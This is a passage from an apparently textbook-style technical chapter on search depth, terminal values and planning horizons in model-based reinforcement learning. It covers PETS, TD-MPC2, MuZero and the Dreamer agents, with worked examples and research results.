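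*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compared random sampling with the cross-entropy method on a simulated running cheetah, using the true simulator as the model. Five rounds of 500 samples with the cross-entropy method gave much higher rewards than 2,500 random samples. PlaNet, the forerunner of the Dreamer agents, and LeWorldModel, which learns from images, also plan by sampling this way.

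### PETS: a learned model and no terminal value

Chua and colleagues used the cross-entropy method in PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). The PETS world model consists of five neural networks, each trained to predict the next state on a separate random resample of the agent's experience. Each network outputs a probability distribution, which represents randomness in the environment. The networks' predictions tend to differ where training data is scarce, and these differences represent uncertainty due to limited data.

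To score a sequence of actions, PETS runs 20 simulated copies of the current state forward through the networks. It averages the reward over the copies at each step and adds up the averages, with no discounting and no terminal value, so the planning horizon equals the search depth.

The four test tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and making the cheetah run. On all four, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. On the cheetah task, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than SAC, another model-free algorithm. The version with a single deterministic network performed worst of the models tested.

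These tasks give a reward at every step that reflects progress, so actions that bring high reward over the next few steps usually lead to high reward later. PETS would choose option B, which gives a single reward after 20 steps, only if its search reached that far.

Searching further can make performance worse. In Chua and colleagues' tests on the cheetah, a deterministic model performed poorly when the search was too long, but PETS was much less sensitive to search length. They attribute this to the simulated copies spreading out, which makes the average reward at distant steps depend less on the chosen actions. In effect, PETS ignores the part of the future it can't predict. This short-sightedness fades as the model improves, but only for steps within the search.

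### What a short search misses

An exact model does not help a planner account for rewards beyond the end of its search. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) tested a planner that searched 10 steps ahead in the true simulator with no learned value function. It did well at walking and running but failed on tasks with sparse rewards, where most steps give no reward. This planner also drew fewer samples than the paper's own agent, so the two are not entirely comparable.

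A search without a terminal value may have to be very deep. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, a 2019 paper, took the candidate plans from one round of planning for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and compared their ranking at each search depth with their ranking in a much longer simulation. The ranking was approximately right at a depth of 80. Short searches often misjudged the plans, partly because a plan that throws the robot forward can score well on momentum until just before the robot falls.

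*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) compared planners of the same depth with and without a learned terminal value, again using an exact model. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. With a short search and no learned value, the humanoid quickly sat up but did not find the sequence of actions needed to stand. The agent with the learned value stood up consistently and did better than the one without it at every depth tested. It also used its uncertainty about values to explore, so the terminal value may not account for the whole difference.

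The same paper bounds the loss in value caused by a terminal value with error at most ε. With an exact model, an agent that searches one step can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For a search of H steps, the paper gives a much smaller bound of 2γ^Hε/(1 − γ^H). This bound is correct for an agent that carries out all H actions before planning again, but an agent that replans after every action can lose up to 2γ^Hε/(1 − γ).

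The difference arises because an agent that keeps replanning can put off a reward forever. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward of 1 now or later, searches two steps ahead, and has γ = 0.9. Its terminal value is 0.062 too high for the state one step after collecting, and 0.062 too low for the state two steps after. Collecting now scores 1 − 0.81 × 0.062, or 0.9498. Waiting one step and then collecting scores 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.062, or 0.9502, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never collects the reward, even though every plan it makes includes doing so. It loses 1, whereas the paper's bound allows a loss of at most 0.53.

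At γ = 0.99, searching five steps ahead instead of one lowers the corrected limit by only about 4%. The accuracy of the terminal value therefore matters far more in the worst case than a few extra steps of search.

### TD-MPC2: three steps of search and a learned value

TD-MPC2 is a learned controller that relies heavily on its terminal value. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, set its search depth to three steps and scored each plan by

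r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

Here z₃ is the model's internal description of the state after three steps, and Q estimates the discounted reward from taking action a₃ in that state and following the agent's learned policy afterwards. The model predicts these internal descriptions without reconstructing images or sensor readings.

The agent learns Q by temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in its name. Training moves the estimate for each state and action towards the reward received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. A distant reward first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on.

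Training also runs TD-MPC2's model forward only a few steps, the same number as in the search, and each step counts half as much in the loss as the one before. The discount factor, in contrast, depends on the length of the task. It is 0.99 for 500-step tasks and 0.95 for 100-step tasks. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, these values give effective planning horizons of 100 and 20 steps, both much longer than the search.

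If the reward is the same at every step and γ = 0.99, about 97% of a plan's score comes from the terminal value. The simulated steps can still determine which plan the agent chooses, because candidate plans may differ more in their immediate effects than in their estimated long-run value.

The planner uses model predictive path integral control, a close relative of the cross-entropy method that gives better-scoring elites more weight. Each decision usually takes six rounds of 512 sequences, with 64 elites. The agent's learned policy proposes 24 of the sequences, so the search starts with some reasonable plans.

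Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The tasks included making a humanoid or dog run, handling objects with a robot arm, and moving a hand driven by simulated muscles. TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier model-based and model-free methods in all four groups of tasks. On one of the hardest tasks, picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of experience.

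They also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once. The average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The search depth was three steps for every size, so these gains came from better learned components, not from simulating further ahead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, but describes reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as unsolved.

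### Varying the depth when there is a terminal value

Search is still useful with a terminal value, because learned values are imperfect. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) varied the search depth in an agent that had to pass through moving gaps in two rotating walls. A learned policy controls the agent unless its next action would lead to a state from which a simple backup policy, such as braking, could not guarantee safety. In that case, a planner looks for a safe way to continue, scoring its plans with a learned terminal value.

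With a search depth of 1, the agent earned much less reward and needed the planner more often than with a depth of 5. It learned faster with a depth of 9 than with 5, but eventually performed equally well with either. This is consistent with the value estimate improving during training, so that extra search helped mainly early on, when the estimate was poor. Banerjee and colleagues gave their planner an exact model, so searching deeper had no downside except the extra computing time.

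Searching deeper with a learned model can reduce performance. *HaM-World* kept its trained networks fixed and varied only the search depth, which was normally 6. The best depth was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At a depth of 20, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

Search depth had a milder effect when researchers trained a separate agent for each depth. In *VIGOR* (2026), agents with depths of 3, 5 and 10 reached similar final performance on two tasks, although the deeper searches slowed learning. The first version of TD-MPC lengthened its search from one step to five during training because its model was unreliable early on. After training, more planning generally improved TD-MPC's performance on a four-legged walking task.

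### Where the terminal value comes from

A terminal value can come from path planning as well as from temporal-difference learning. Hatch and Boots point out that many path-planning algorithms compute approximate values for the states they visit while searching for a solution. A controller can use these values directly as terminal values, so its own search can stay short while a separate search, perhaps with a simpler model, supplies the long-run estimate.

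Recent successors to TD-MPC2 also change how the controller uses its value estimates. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies a learned value to every point along a vehicle's simulated path, not only the last. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) changes the terminal value used to score plans and two parts of training, and tests the agent on difficult humanoid tasks. The agent's average score was 296 without the new terminal value. The average was 530 with the new terminal value but without the change to how the agent learned its values, which was higher than the complete agent's average. The 530 result varied widely between runs, so it is weak evidence about which changes help.

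A terminal value can be useful even if it is far from correct. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) gave an agent a rough guess h of each state's long-run value, added part of this guess to the reward, and lowered the discount factor to compensate. For λ between 0 and 1, the new reward is r + (1 − λ)γh(s'), where s' is the next state, and the new discount factor is λγ.

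They illustrated the method in a corridor of ten states, where the best policy was to keep going right despite a penalty on the way. Setting λ = 0.5 lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45. With no guess (h = 0), the agent acted short-sightedly. It found the best policy when h was the value of moving at random, but not when h was the value of following the short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less reward than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend along the corridor as the optimal values.

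At λ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward. Cheng and colleagues note that it can still act optimally over the long run if h is exactly the optimal value. The reward then includes all the information about later consequences that the agent needs, like the supervisor's two points for option B.

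## MuZero: searching further than the model was trained to predict

TD-MPC2 trains its model over three steps and searches the same three steps ahead. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, trains its model over five steps but often searches 15 or more steps ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching with the exact rules. MuZero receives only the legal moves in the current position and learns the rest from its own play. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same algorithm also set a record for the average score across 57 Atari video games.

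### Three networks and a five-step loss

MuZero consists of three neural networks.

- The representation network converts recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. In Go, its input is the last 8 board positions. In Atari, it is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
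- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy.

The representation and dynamics networks together form a one-step world model. The prediction network gives the planner terminal values and suggestions about which actions to try.

In training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, computes its hidden state, and applies the dynamics network K = 5 times, using the actions that the agent really took. It then adds up the prediction errors at every step:

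loss = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)]

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the predicted reward, value and policy after k steps, and uₖ, zₖ and πₖ are their targets. Each ℓ measures the size of an error. There is no reward term at k = 0, and a further term penalizes large network weights. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The policy target is the set of action probabilities that a search produced at that point in the game. For board games, the value target is the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). For Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next 10 rewards plus γ¹⁰ times the value a search estimated for the position 10 steps later.

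The training horizon is five steps in the sense that the dynamics network runs at most five times in a row during training. But the value target at each of those steps can depend on a result 200 moves later, so the model is trained for more than short-range accuracy. The hidden state after five steps must contain whatever the prediction network needs to estimate that distant outcome.

### Value equivalence

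The loss never compares a hidden state with the real board or screen, so a model can leave out anything that does not help predict rewards, values and policies. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea.

For a policy and a function v that assigns a number to each state, a Bellman update replaces each state's number with the expected immediate reward under that policy plus γ times the average of v over the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions rules out more models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only an exact model of the environment remains.

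Planning does not need that much. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many different models can do this for all policies at once, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. In the running example, option B gives a reward of 10 after 20 steps, which has a discounted value of 3.6. A model in which B gives a reward of 3.6 immediately and the episode then ends has the right value for B and leads to the right choice, although it is wrong about everything that happens in between. The reward term in MuZero's loss would penalize this model, but the loss allows similar freedom in the hidden states.

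The 2021 paper also shows why a model trained over a short horizon can give correct values over the whole future. Suppose that, for some policy and from every state, the model's rewards over the next five steps plus γ⁵ times the true value of the state it reaches equal the true value of the starting state. One can then replace the true value at the fifth step with the same expression, starting from there, and repeat. After n rounds, the remaining true value has a weight of γ⁵ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the model's own rewards over the whole future add up to the correct value. The same argument works for any number of steps.

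This result is exact only if the model passes the check exactly. If the five-step sum is off by up to ε, the argument behind the simulation lemma limits the error over the whole future to ε/(1 − γ⁵), which is about 67ε at γ = 0.997. The result also applies only to the policies that the check covers. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of this error. However, MuZero trains on games played by its own policies, so it is unclear how well the model evaluates other policies.

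### Monte Carlo tree search

At every real move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible futures from the current hidden state. Each step of the search, called a simulation, adds one new state to the tree. Older versions of the method estimated a new state's value by playing random moves to the end of the game, which is why the name includes "Monte Carlo". MuZero uses its value estimate instead.

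A simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each state it picks the action with the highest rating, which is approximately

Q + 1.25 × P × √N/(1 + n)

Q is the action's average score so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P, the policy prior, is the probability that the policy network gave the action. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose an action at this state, and n is the number that chose this action. The factor 1.25 rises slowly as N grows. The second term favours actions that have a high policy prior and that the search has rarely tried.

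Suppose a search has run 100 simulations. Move X has a prior of 0.5, an average score of 0.6 and 80 visits, which gives it a rating of 0.68. Move Y has a prior of 0.1, an average score of 0.5 and 5 visits. Its rating is 0.71, so the next simulation tries Y. Move Z has a prior of 0.001 and no visits. Untried moves start with an average score (Q) of 0, so Z's rating is about 0.01. If X's average stays at 0.6, the search will need more than 50,000 simulations before it tries Z.

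When the simulation reaches an action it has not tried before, the dynamics network runs once to produce a new hidden state, and the prediction network evaluates that state. MuZero therefore reaches a state 20 steps below the root by applying the dynamics network 20 times, each time to the previous hidden state. In the last stage, the backup, MuZero computes a score from the predicted rewards and the value of the new state. A controller with a terminal value does the same, except that each MuZero simulation can stop at a different depth. MuZero includes the score in the running average Q of every action along the path, counting a good result for one player as a bad one for the other in two-player games. After the last simulation, it chooses an action at the root based on how many visits each received.

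### Three horizons in one agent

| | Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | 5 moves | 5 decisions |
| Simulations per decision in training | 800 | 50 |
| Search depth | Differs between branches | Differs between branches |
| Planning horizon | End of the game | About 333 decisions (γ = 0.997) |

Atari games run at 60 frames per second and each decision lasts four frames, so five decisions cover a third of a second, while 333 cover about 22 seconds. A reward 1,000 decisions away still keeps 5% of its weight.

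Researchers have to measure the search depth because it is not a setting. Schrittwieser and colleagues plotted the distribution of depths in their tests, with a line marking the five-step training horizon. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports average depths for smaller MuZero agents, also trained over five steps. In Go on a 9×9 board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the average depth was about 15 with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. In Pong, an Atari game with far fewer possible actions, it was about 15 with 50 simulations and 30 with more than 400.

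### Giving the search more time

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the search time of fully trained networks to test whether MuZero's model could support larger searches than those used in training. In Go, training had used 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. They tested searches of up to 10 seconds, or roughly 80,000 simulations at that speed. MuZero kept improving and matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator.

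In Atari, MuZero's performance improved slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, twice the number used in training. It then levelled off, and declined slightly with much larger searches. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller in Atari because the model was less accurate there, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues ran a similar test in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), using two Atari games, three control tasks, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. With the learned model, increasing the search to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points relative to the normal agent, which used 10 to 50. Replacing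 the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. On most of these tasks, the trained agent had little left to gain from search, even with a perfect model.

Ms. Pacman was a clear exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the exact simulator, but the simulator also contained information the agent could not observe, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

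### More simulations and deeper trees

Using a hundred times as many simulations can make a search far less than a hundred times as deep, because each simulation adds one state, which can extend the longest line or start a new branch near the root. In the 9×9 Go agents of Guei and colleagues, going from 400 simulations to more than 10,000 only doubled the average depth. The scaling test in Go is therefore good evidence that MuZero's model can support much larger searches, but weaker evidence about very long rollouts.

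Hamrick and colleagues tested the effect of search depth by capping the tree at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or leaving it unlimited, with the same number of simulations each time. They used search only during training, then measured how well the policy network performed without it. In most of their eight tasks, the cap made little difference. Deeper trees helped in 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum), but hurt in Minipacman. Even in Go and Sokoban, a two-step limit gave reasonable results.

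The number of simulations during training had a stronger effect. Agents generally learned better policies with more simulations, although too many were harmful in several tasks. With a terminal value, an agent can benefit from comparing more actions without looking further ahead.

### Predictions beyond the fifth step

MuZero's hidden states are hard to interpret, and they need not follow the path that real observations would produce. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained agents with hidden states of only four numbers on MountainCar, a simple task where a car has to climb a hill. For one successful run, they computed the hidden states both by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first one and applying the dynamics network from there. The loss does not require the two paths to match, and they ended up in different regions of the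 hidden space.

Despite this mismatch, the prediction network can learn to give correct values in both regions. But it has to learn some of the same information twice, and de Vries and colleagues point out that this could waste its ability to generalize. They proposed penalizing the distance between the two paths.

To see what the hidden states contain, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. Adding the decoder changes the training, but playing strength remained similar overall. In Go and Gomoku, the reconstructions were good over short rollouts and blurry in places by 20 steps. Even when the model ran from the opening position to the end of the game, its predictions followed the real game fairly well. In the three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong), only the five-step predictions stayed close to the real game.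 Small moving objects, such as the ball and the ghosts, were the most likely to blur.

Errors in the predicted values also tended to grow, but only up to a limit. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so averaging over many states, as Monte Carlo tree search does in its backup, reduced the error considerably. For example, if the errors in 25 values are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.06. In Pong, the values were consistently too high or consistently too low, so averaging made no difference, but the error stayed within a narrow range.

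MuZero's search can also continue past the end of the game, because it does not stop at final positions as AlphaZero's does. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found search trees in which White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the predicted values still favoured Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

These agents trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move. More simulations at test time continued to help in Go and Gomoku, but made no difference in Pong, where the agents already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. These results are roughly what one would expect from the reconstructions. Go and Gomoku have deterministic rules, and the board shows nearly everything that matters, so a one-step model can be almost exact and remain useful over many steps.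 Atari screens are more complex, and the model's errors grow faster.

### Plans unlike the training data

Even a model that predicts familiar play well may predict the results of other plans poorly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using 80 agents across three deterministic environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. They compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real total. Neither total included the value network's estimate of later rewards.

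The models' predictions for the agent's own behaviour were highly accurate over the shortest horizons, but the error grew with every increase in the horizon. This happened within the training horizon (10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 for Breakout). The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their data.

He and colleagues then examined every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents adopted later. This limits search, because a longer search will not reveal a good but unfamiliar strategy if the model does not predict that it is good.

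They also tested planning without the value network, using random rollouts through the model to evaluate new states. When they gave every action the same prior, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with an exact model. With the learned prior, planning in the model improved somewhat on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

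The prior helps partly by keeping the search where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, simulations that followed the learned prior had smaller prediction errors than those that followed a uniform one. This effect can be strong, as with move Z in the earlier example. The policy network gives Z a very low probability, so the search almost never visits it, and the model's errors about its consequences do no harm. But the search would also miss Z if it were the best move.

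This study included no board games, so its results do not contradict the scaling test in Go. Together, the studies suggest that a model trained to predict five steps ahead can support a much longer search if its one-step predictions are nearly exact, or if the search stays close to situations the model saw in training.

### How much the value network contributes

In board games, MuZero's model predicts no rewards, so its search scores come entirely from the value network. In Atari, predicted rewards also count, but only a little. If the reward is the same at every step, a simulation 15 steps deep gets about 96% of its score from the value network's estimate at the final step. Without that estimate, the planning horizon would shrink from hundreds of decisions to 15, or one second of play.

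The value network can only learn about rewards that the agent has found. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, MuZero's average score was 0, while human testers averaged 4,753. A discount factor of 0.997 does not help if the agent has found no reward.

The value network's estimates are also unreliable in unfamiliar states. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the prior and picks the one with the highest value it finds. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the exact simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and taking the best was much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator made no errors, the errors came from the value network, which overrated states that the agent seldom visited. This is the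 planner overfitting described earlier, except that the planner exploits errors in the terminal value rather than in the world model.

Agents trained with search keep much of its benefit when they stop using it. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents that used tree search for some purposes and not others, and scored them on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full MuZero agent.

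| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

The agent in the top row still looked one step ahead to compute its training targets. Its training horizon was also one step, while the others' was five, so the comparison does not show how much of its lower score was due to the shorter training horizon.

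The 90.3% agent did not simulate anything when choosing actions in the final test. It scored at least 87% on six of the eight tasks, but only 55.5% on 9×9 Go and 32.6% on Acrobot. So on most tasks, an agent with a search depth of zero performed almost as well as one that searched. Switching off the search did not make the agent myopic, because its policy network had learned to imitate searches whose scores accounted for rewards far in the future.

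## Dreamer: learning behaviour from short imagined futures

Some of the MuZero agents searched only during training, but Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, never searches. It uses its world model only in training, to generate short rollouts from which it learns a policy. The Dreamer papers call these rollouts "imagined". Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, which had the same kind of world model but did search.

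### PlaNet: a one-step loss and a 12-step search

In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced PlaNet, which controls simulated bodies from camera images. A single image leaves out relevant information such as speed, so PlaNet's world model, called a recurrent state-space model, keeps an internal state with two parts. The deterministic part is a memory, which a recurrent neural network updates from the previous state and action. The stochastic part is sampled from a distribution that depends on the memory.

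The stochastic and deterministic parts make up for each other's weaknesses. A purely stochastic model tends to lose information over many steps, while a purely deterministic one can represent only a single future, which makes its mistakes easier for a planner to exploit. In the experiments, PlaNet did not learn without the stochastic part.

An encoder network, which sees the images, infers the state at each step. The loss for step t is then

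−ln p(oₜ | sₜ) + KL[q(sₜ | images up to oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first term is large when the image oₜ is hard to reconstruct from the state sₜ, and a similar term covers the reward. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over states given the new image, p is the distribution the model predicts without it, and KL measures how much they differ. Each prediction starts from a state that the encoder has already corrected with the previous image, so the training horizon is one step. The memory can still learn to carry information across more than one step, because training uses sequences of 50 steps.

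Hafner and colleagues suspected that this loss would not be enough. A network of limited size has to accept some errors, and those that matter least when predicting one step ahead may matter more ten steps ahead. They therefore tried latent overshooting, which also runs the model for two, three and more steps without new images and compares each predicted state with the one the encoder infers from the images up to that point. Because the comparison uses internal states, the model never has to generate the images in between.

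Latent overshooting substantially improved several other models, but slightly reduced the performance of the recurrent state-space model. The final PlaNet agent does without it, as does the first Dreamer. (Other multi-step losses have given different results on other models.)

To choose an action, PlaNet searches 12 steps ahead with the cross-entropy method, using ten rounds of 1,000 action sequences. It scores each sequence by summing the predicted rewards, with no terminal value, and replans at every step. Each step repeats an action two to eight times, depending on the task, so the planning horizon is 24 to 96 simulator steps.

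PlaNet averaged 816 out of 1,000 on six tasks, and the same planner averaged 880 with the true simulator in place of the learned model. A model trained to predict one step ahead was therefore nearly good enough for a 12-step search. Longer searches would not necessarily have helped. On the running cheetah, with the true simulator, 6 steps were too few and about 8 were best. Much longer searches did worse because the planner had more sequences to search through.

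### Training an actor and a critic inside the model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the search with two more networks. The actor is a policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state under that policy.

1. The agent replays 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps, and the encoder infers the state at each step. This gives 2,500 starting states.
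2. From each starting state, the model runs forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions.
3. The agent computes a return for each imagined state from the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates.
4. Training moves the critic towards these returns and changes the actor so as to increase them.

Between bouts of training, the actor controls the body for an episode, and the agent adds the new experience to its records.

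The first Dreamer improves its actor by differentiating through the model. Every imagined step is a neural-network computation, so the agent can calculate how a slight change in an action would alter the returns that follow. DreamerV3 uses a simpler rule. It makes an imagined action more likely if the return is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is lower.

On 20 control tasks, the first Dreamer averaged 823, compared with 332 for PlaNet after the same amount of experience. To find out how much of this gain came from the critic, Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor on the imagined rewards alone, ignoring everything after the last imagined step. This actor and PlaNet both did well at tasks such as walking, where good reactions are enough, but not at Acrobot or the one-legged Hopper, where the reward for an action comes later. All three agents used the same type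 of world model, so a better model does not explain Dreamer's advantage on those tasks.

### The λ-return

Dreamer can estimate the value of an imagined state as the score of an n-step plan, with the critic's estimate v as the terminal value:

Vₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ)

With a small n, the estimate depends heavily on the critic, which may be wrong. With a large n, it depends on more model predictions and more random choices by the actor, so it is noisier and can include more model error.

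Dreamer avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them. For a rollout of 15 steps, the λ-return (lambda-return) is

R = (1 − λ)(V₁ + λV₂ + λ²V₃ + … + λ¹³V₁₄) + λ¹⁴V₁₅

The weights add up to 1. At Dreamer's setting of λ = 0.95, V₁ gets 5% of the weight and V₁₅ gets 49%. On average, the critic's value estimate replaces the imagined rewards after 10.7 steps.

There is no need to compute the 15 estimates separately. Each of them begins with r₀. After that, V₁ relies on the critic's estimate for s₁, while the others continue with a shorter estimate that starts from s₁. Grouping the terms this way gives

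R₀ = r₀ + γ[(1 − λ)v(s₁) + λR₁]

where R₁ is the λ-return from s₁. The agent sets R₁₅ = v(s₁₅) and works backwards to R₀. If the model predicts that the episode ends at some step, the later terms drop out.

The running example shows how a reward beyond the end of the rollout enters this sum. Option B pays 10 after 20 steps. Suppose that γ = 0.997, as in DreamerV3, the critic starts at 0 for every state, the actor always continues with B, and each round sets the critic's estimates to the latest λ-returns. In the first round, a rollout that starts with 10 steps to go includes the reward, which raises the estimate for its starting state to 5.8. A rollout that starts with 20 steps to go stops before the reward, so the estimate for its starting state stays at 0. In the second round, this longer-range estimate rises to 5.2, because the same rollout now ends in states whose estimates rose in the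 first round. Further rounds bring it to the correct value of 9.4.

Each round can carry information about a reward back by 15 steps, so a reward 300 steps away takes 21 rounds to affect the critic's estimate. The discount factor therefore sets the limit on the planning horizon. DreamerV3 uses the same discount factor as MuZero in Atari, 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues give DreamerV3's settings in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) and in an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The text of both versions gives a prediction horizon of 16, while the settings table in the earlier version lists rollouts of 15 steps. The 16 probably includes the starting state.

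| | PlaNet | First Dreamer | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training horizon of the model | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |
| Rollouts for training the actor | None | 15 steps | 15 steps |
| Search depth when acting | 12 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Discount factor | None | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Planning horizon | 12 steps | About 100 steps | About 333 steps |

DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and outperformed MuZero on Atari with much less computation. Its world model relies mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, while MuZero's model learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and policies. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the model's internal states, performance fell far more than when they did the same with the reward and value losses.

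### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known test of Dreamer's foresight is finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps at 20 actions per second.

DreamerV3 learned the task from scratch. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The three other algorithms tested found none. One of them, PPO, had the same discount factor as DreamerV3, so a long planning horizon alone was not sufficient.

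A planning horizon of 333 steps is also only about 17 seconds of Minecraft. At γ = 0.997, the reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away is discounted to less than one part in 10³⁰ of its value, so it cannot have influenced how the agent began an episode. But the agent also received a reward of 1 for each of 11 earlier items, from the first log to the iron pickaxe, and each reward only had to influence the steps leading up to it. By choosing which items to reward, the designers supplied much of the long-range plan, like the supervisor who gives the agent 2 points for choosing option B.

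Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game. Its world model is a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and generates each new frame by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The agent first learns to imitate the recorded players. It then improves its policy on imagined rollouts, again with λ-returns and γ = 0.997, while the world model stays fixed.

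Dreamer 4's world model takes the frames it generates as input, so small flaws can build up. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames to make the model less sensitive to their flaws. The network also learns to predict the clean frame directly, whereas the standard method predicts the difference between the clean frame and the noise. This change cut a standard measure of error in 20-second generated videos from 124 to 57. The model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, which is shorter than the agent's planning horizon. Items in the agent's inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

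Generating imagined frames by removing noise step by step takes a lot of compute. Dreamer 4 runs its network four times per frame. In *Horizon Imagination*, Cohen, Nabati and colleagues (2026) reduced this kind of computation by denoising several future frames in parallel, and their agents performed as well with half the denoising steps.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, while the policy that only imitated the players never found one. Training on imagined rollouts raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%.

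This result also depended on a long-range plan supplied to the agent. During the test, the agent followed a fixed sequence of 25 subtasks, starting with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks. An imitation policy made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with such instructions and 0.1% without them. Hafner and colleagues suggest finding such subgoals automatically as future work.

### How long the imagined rollouts should be

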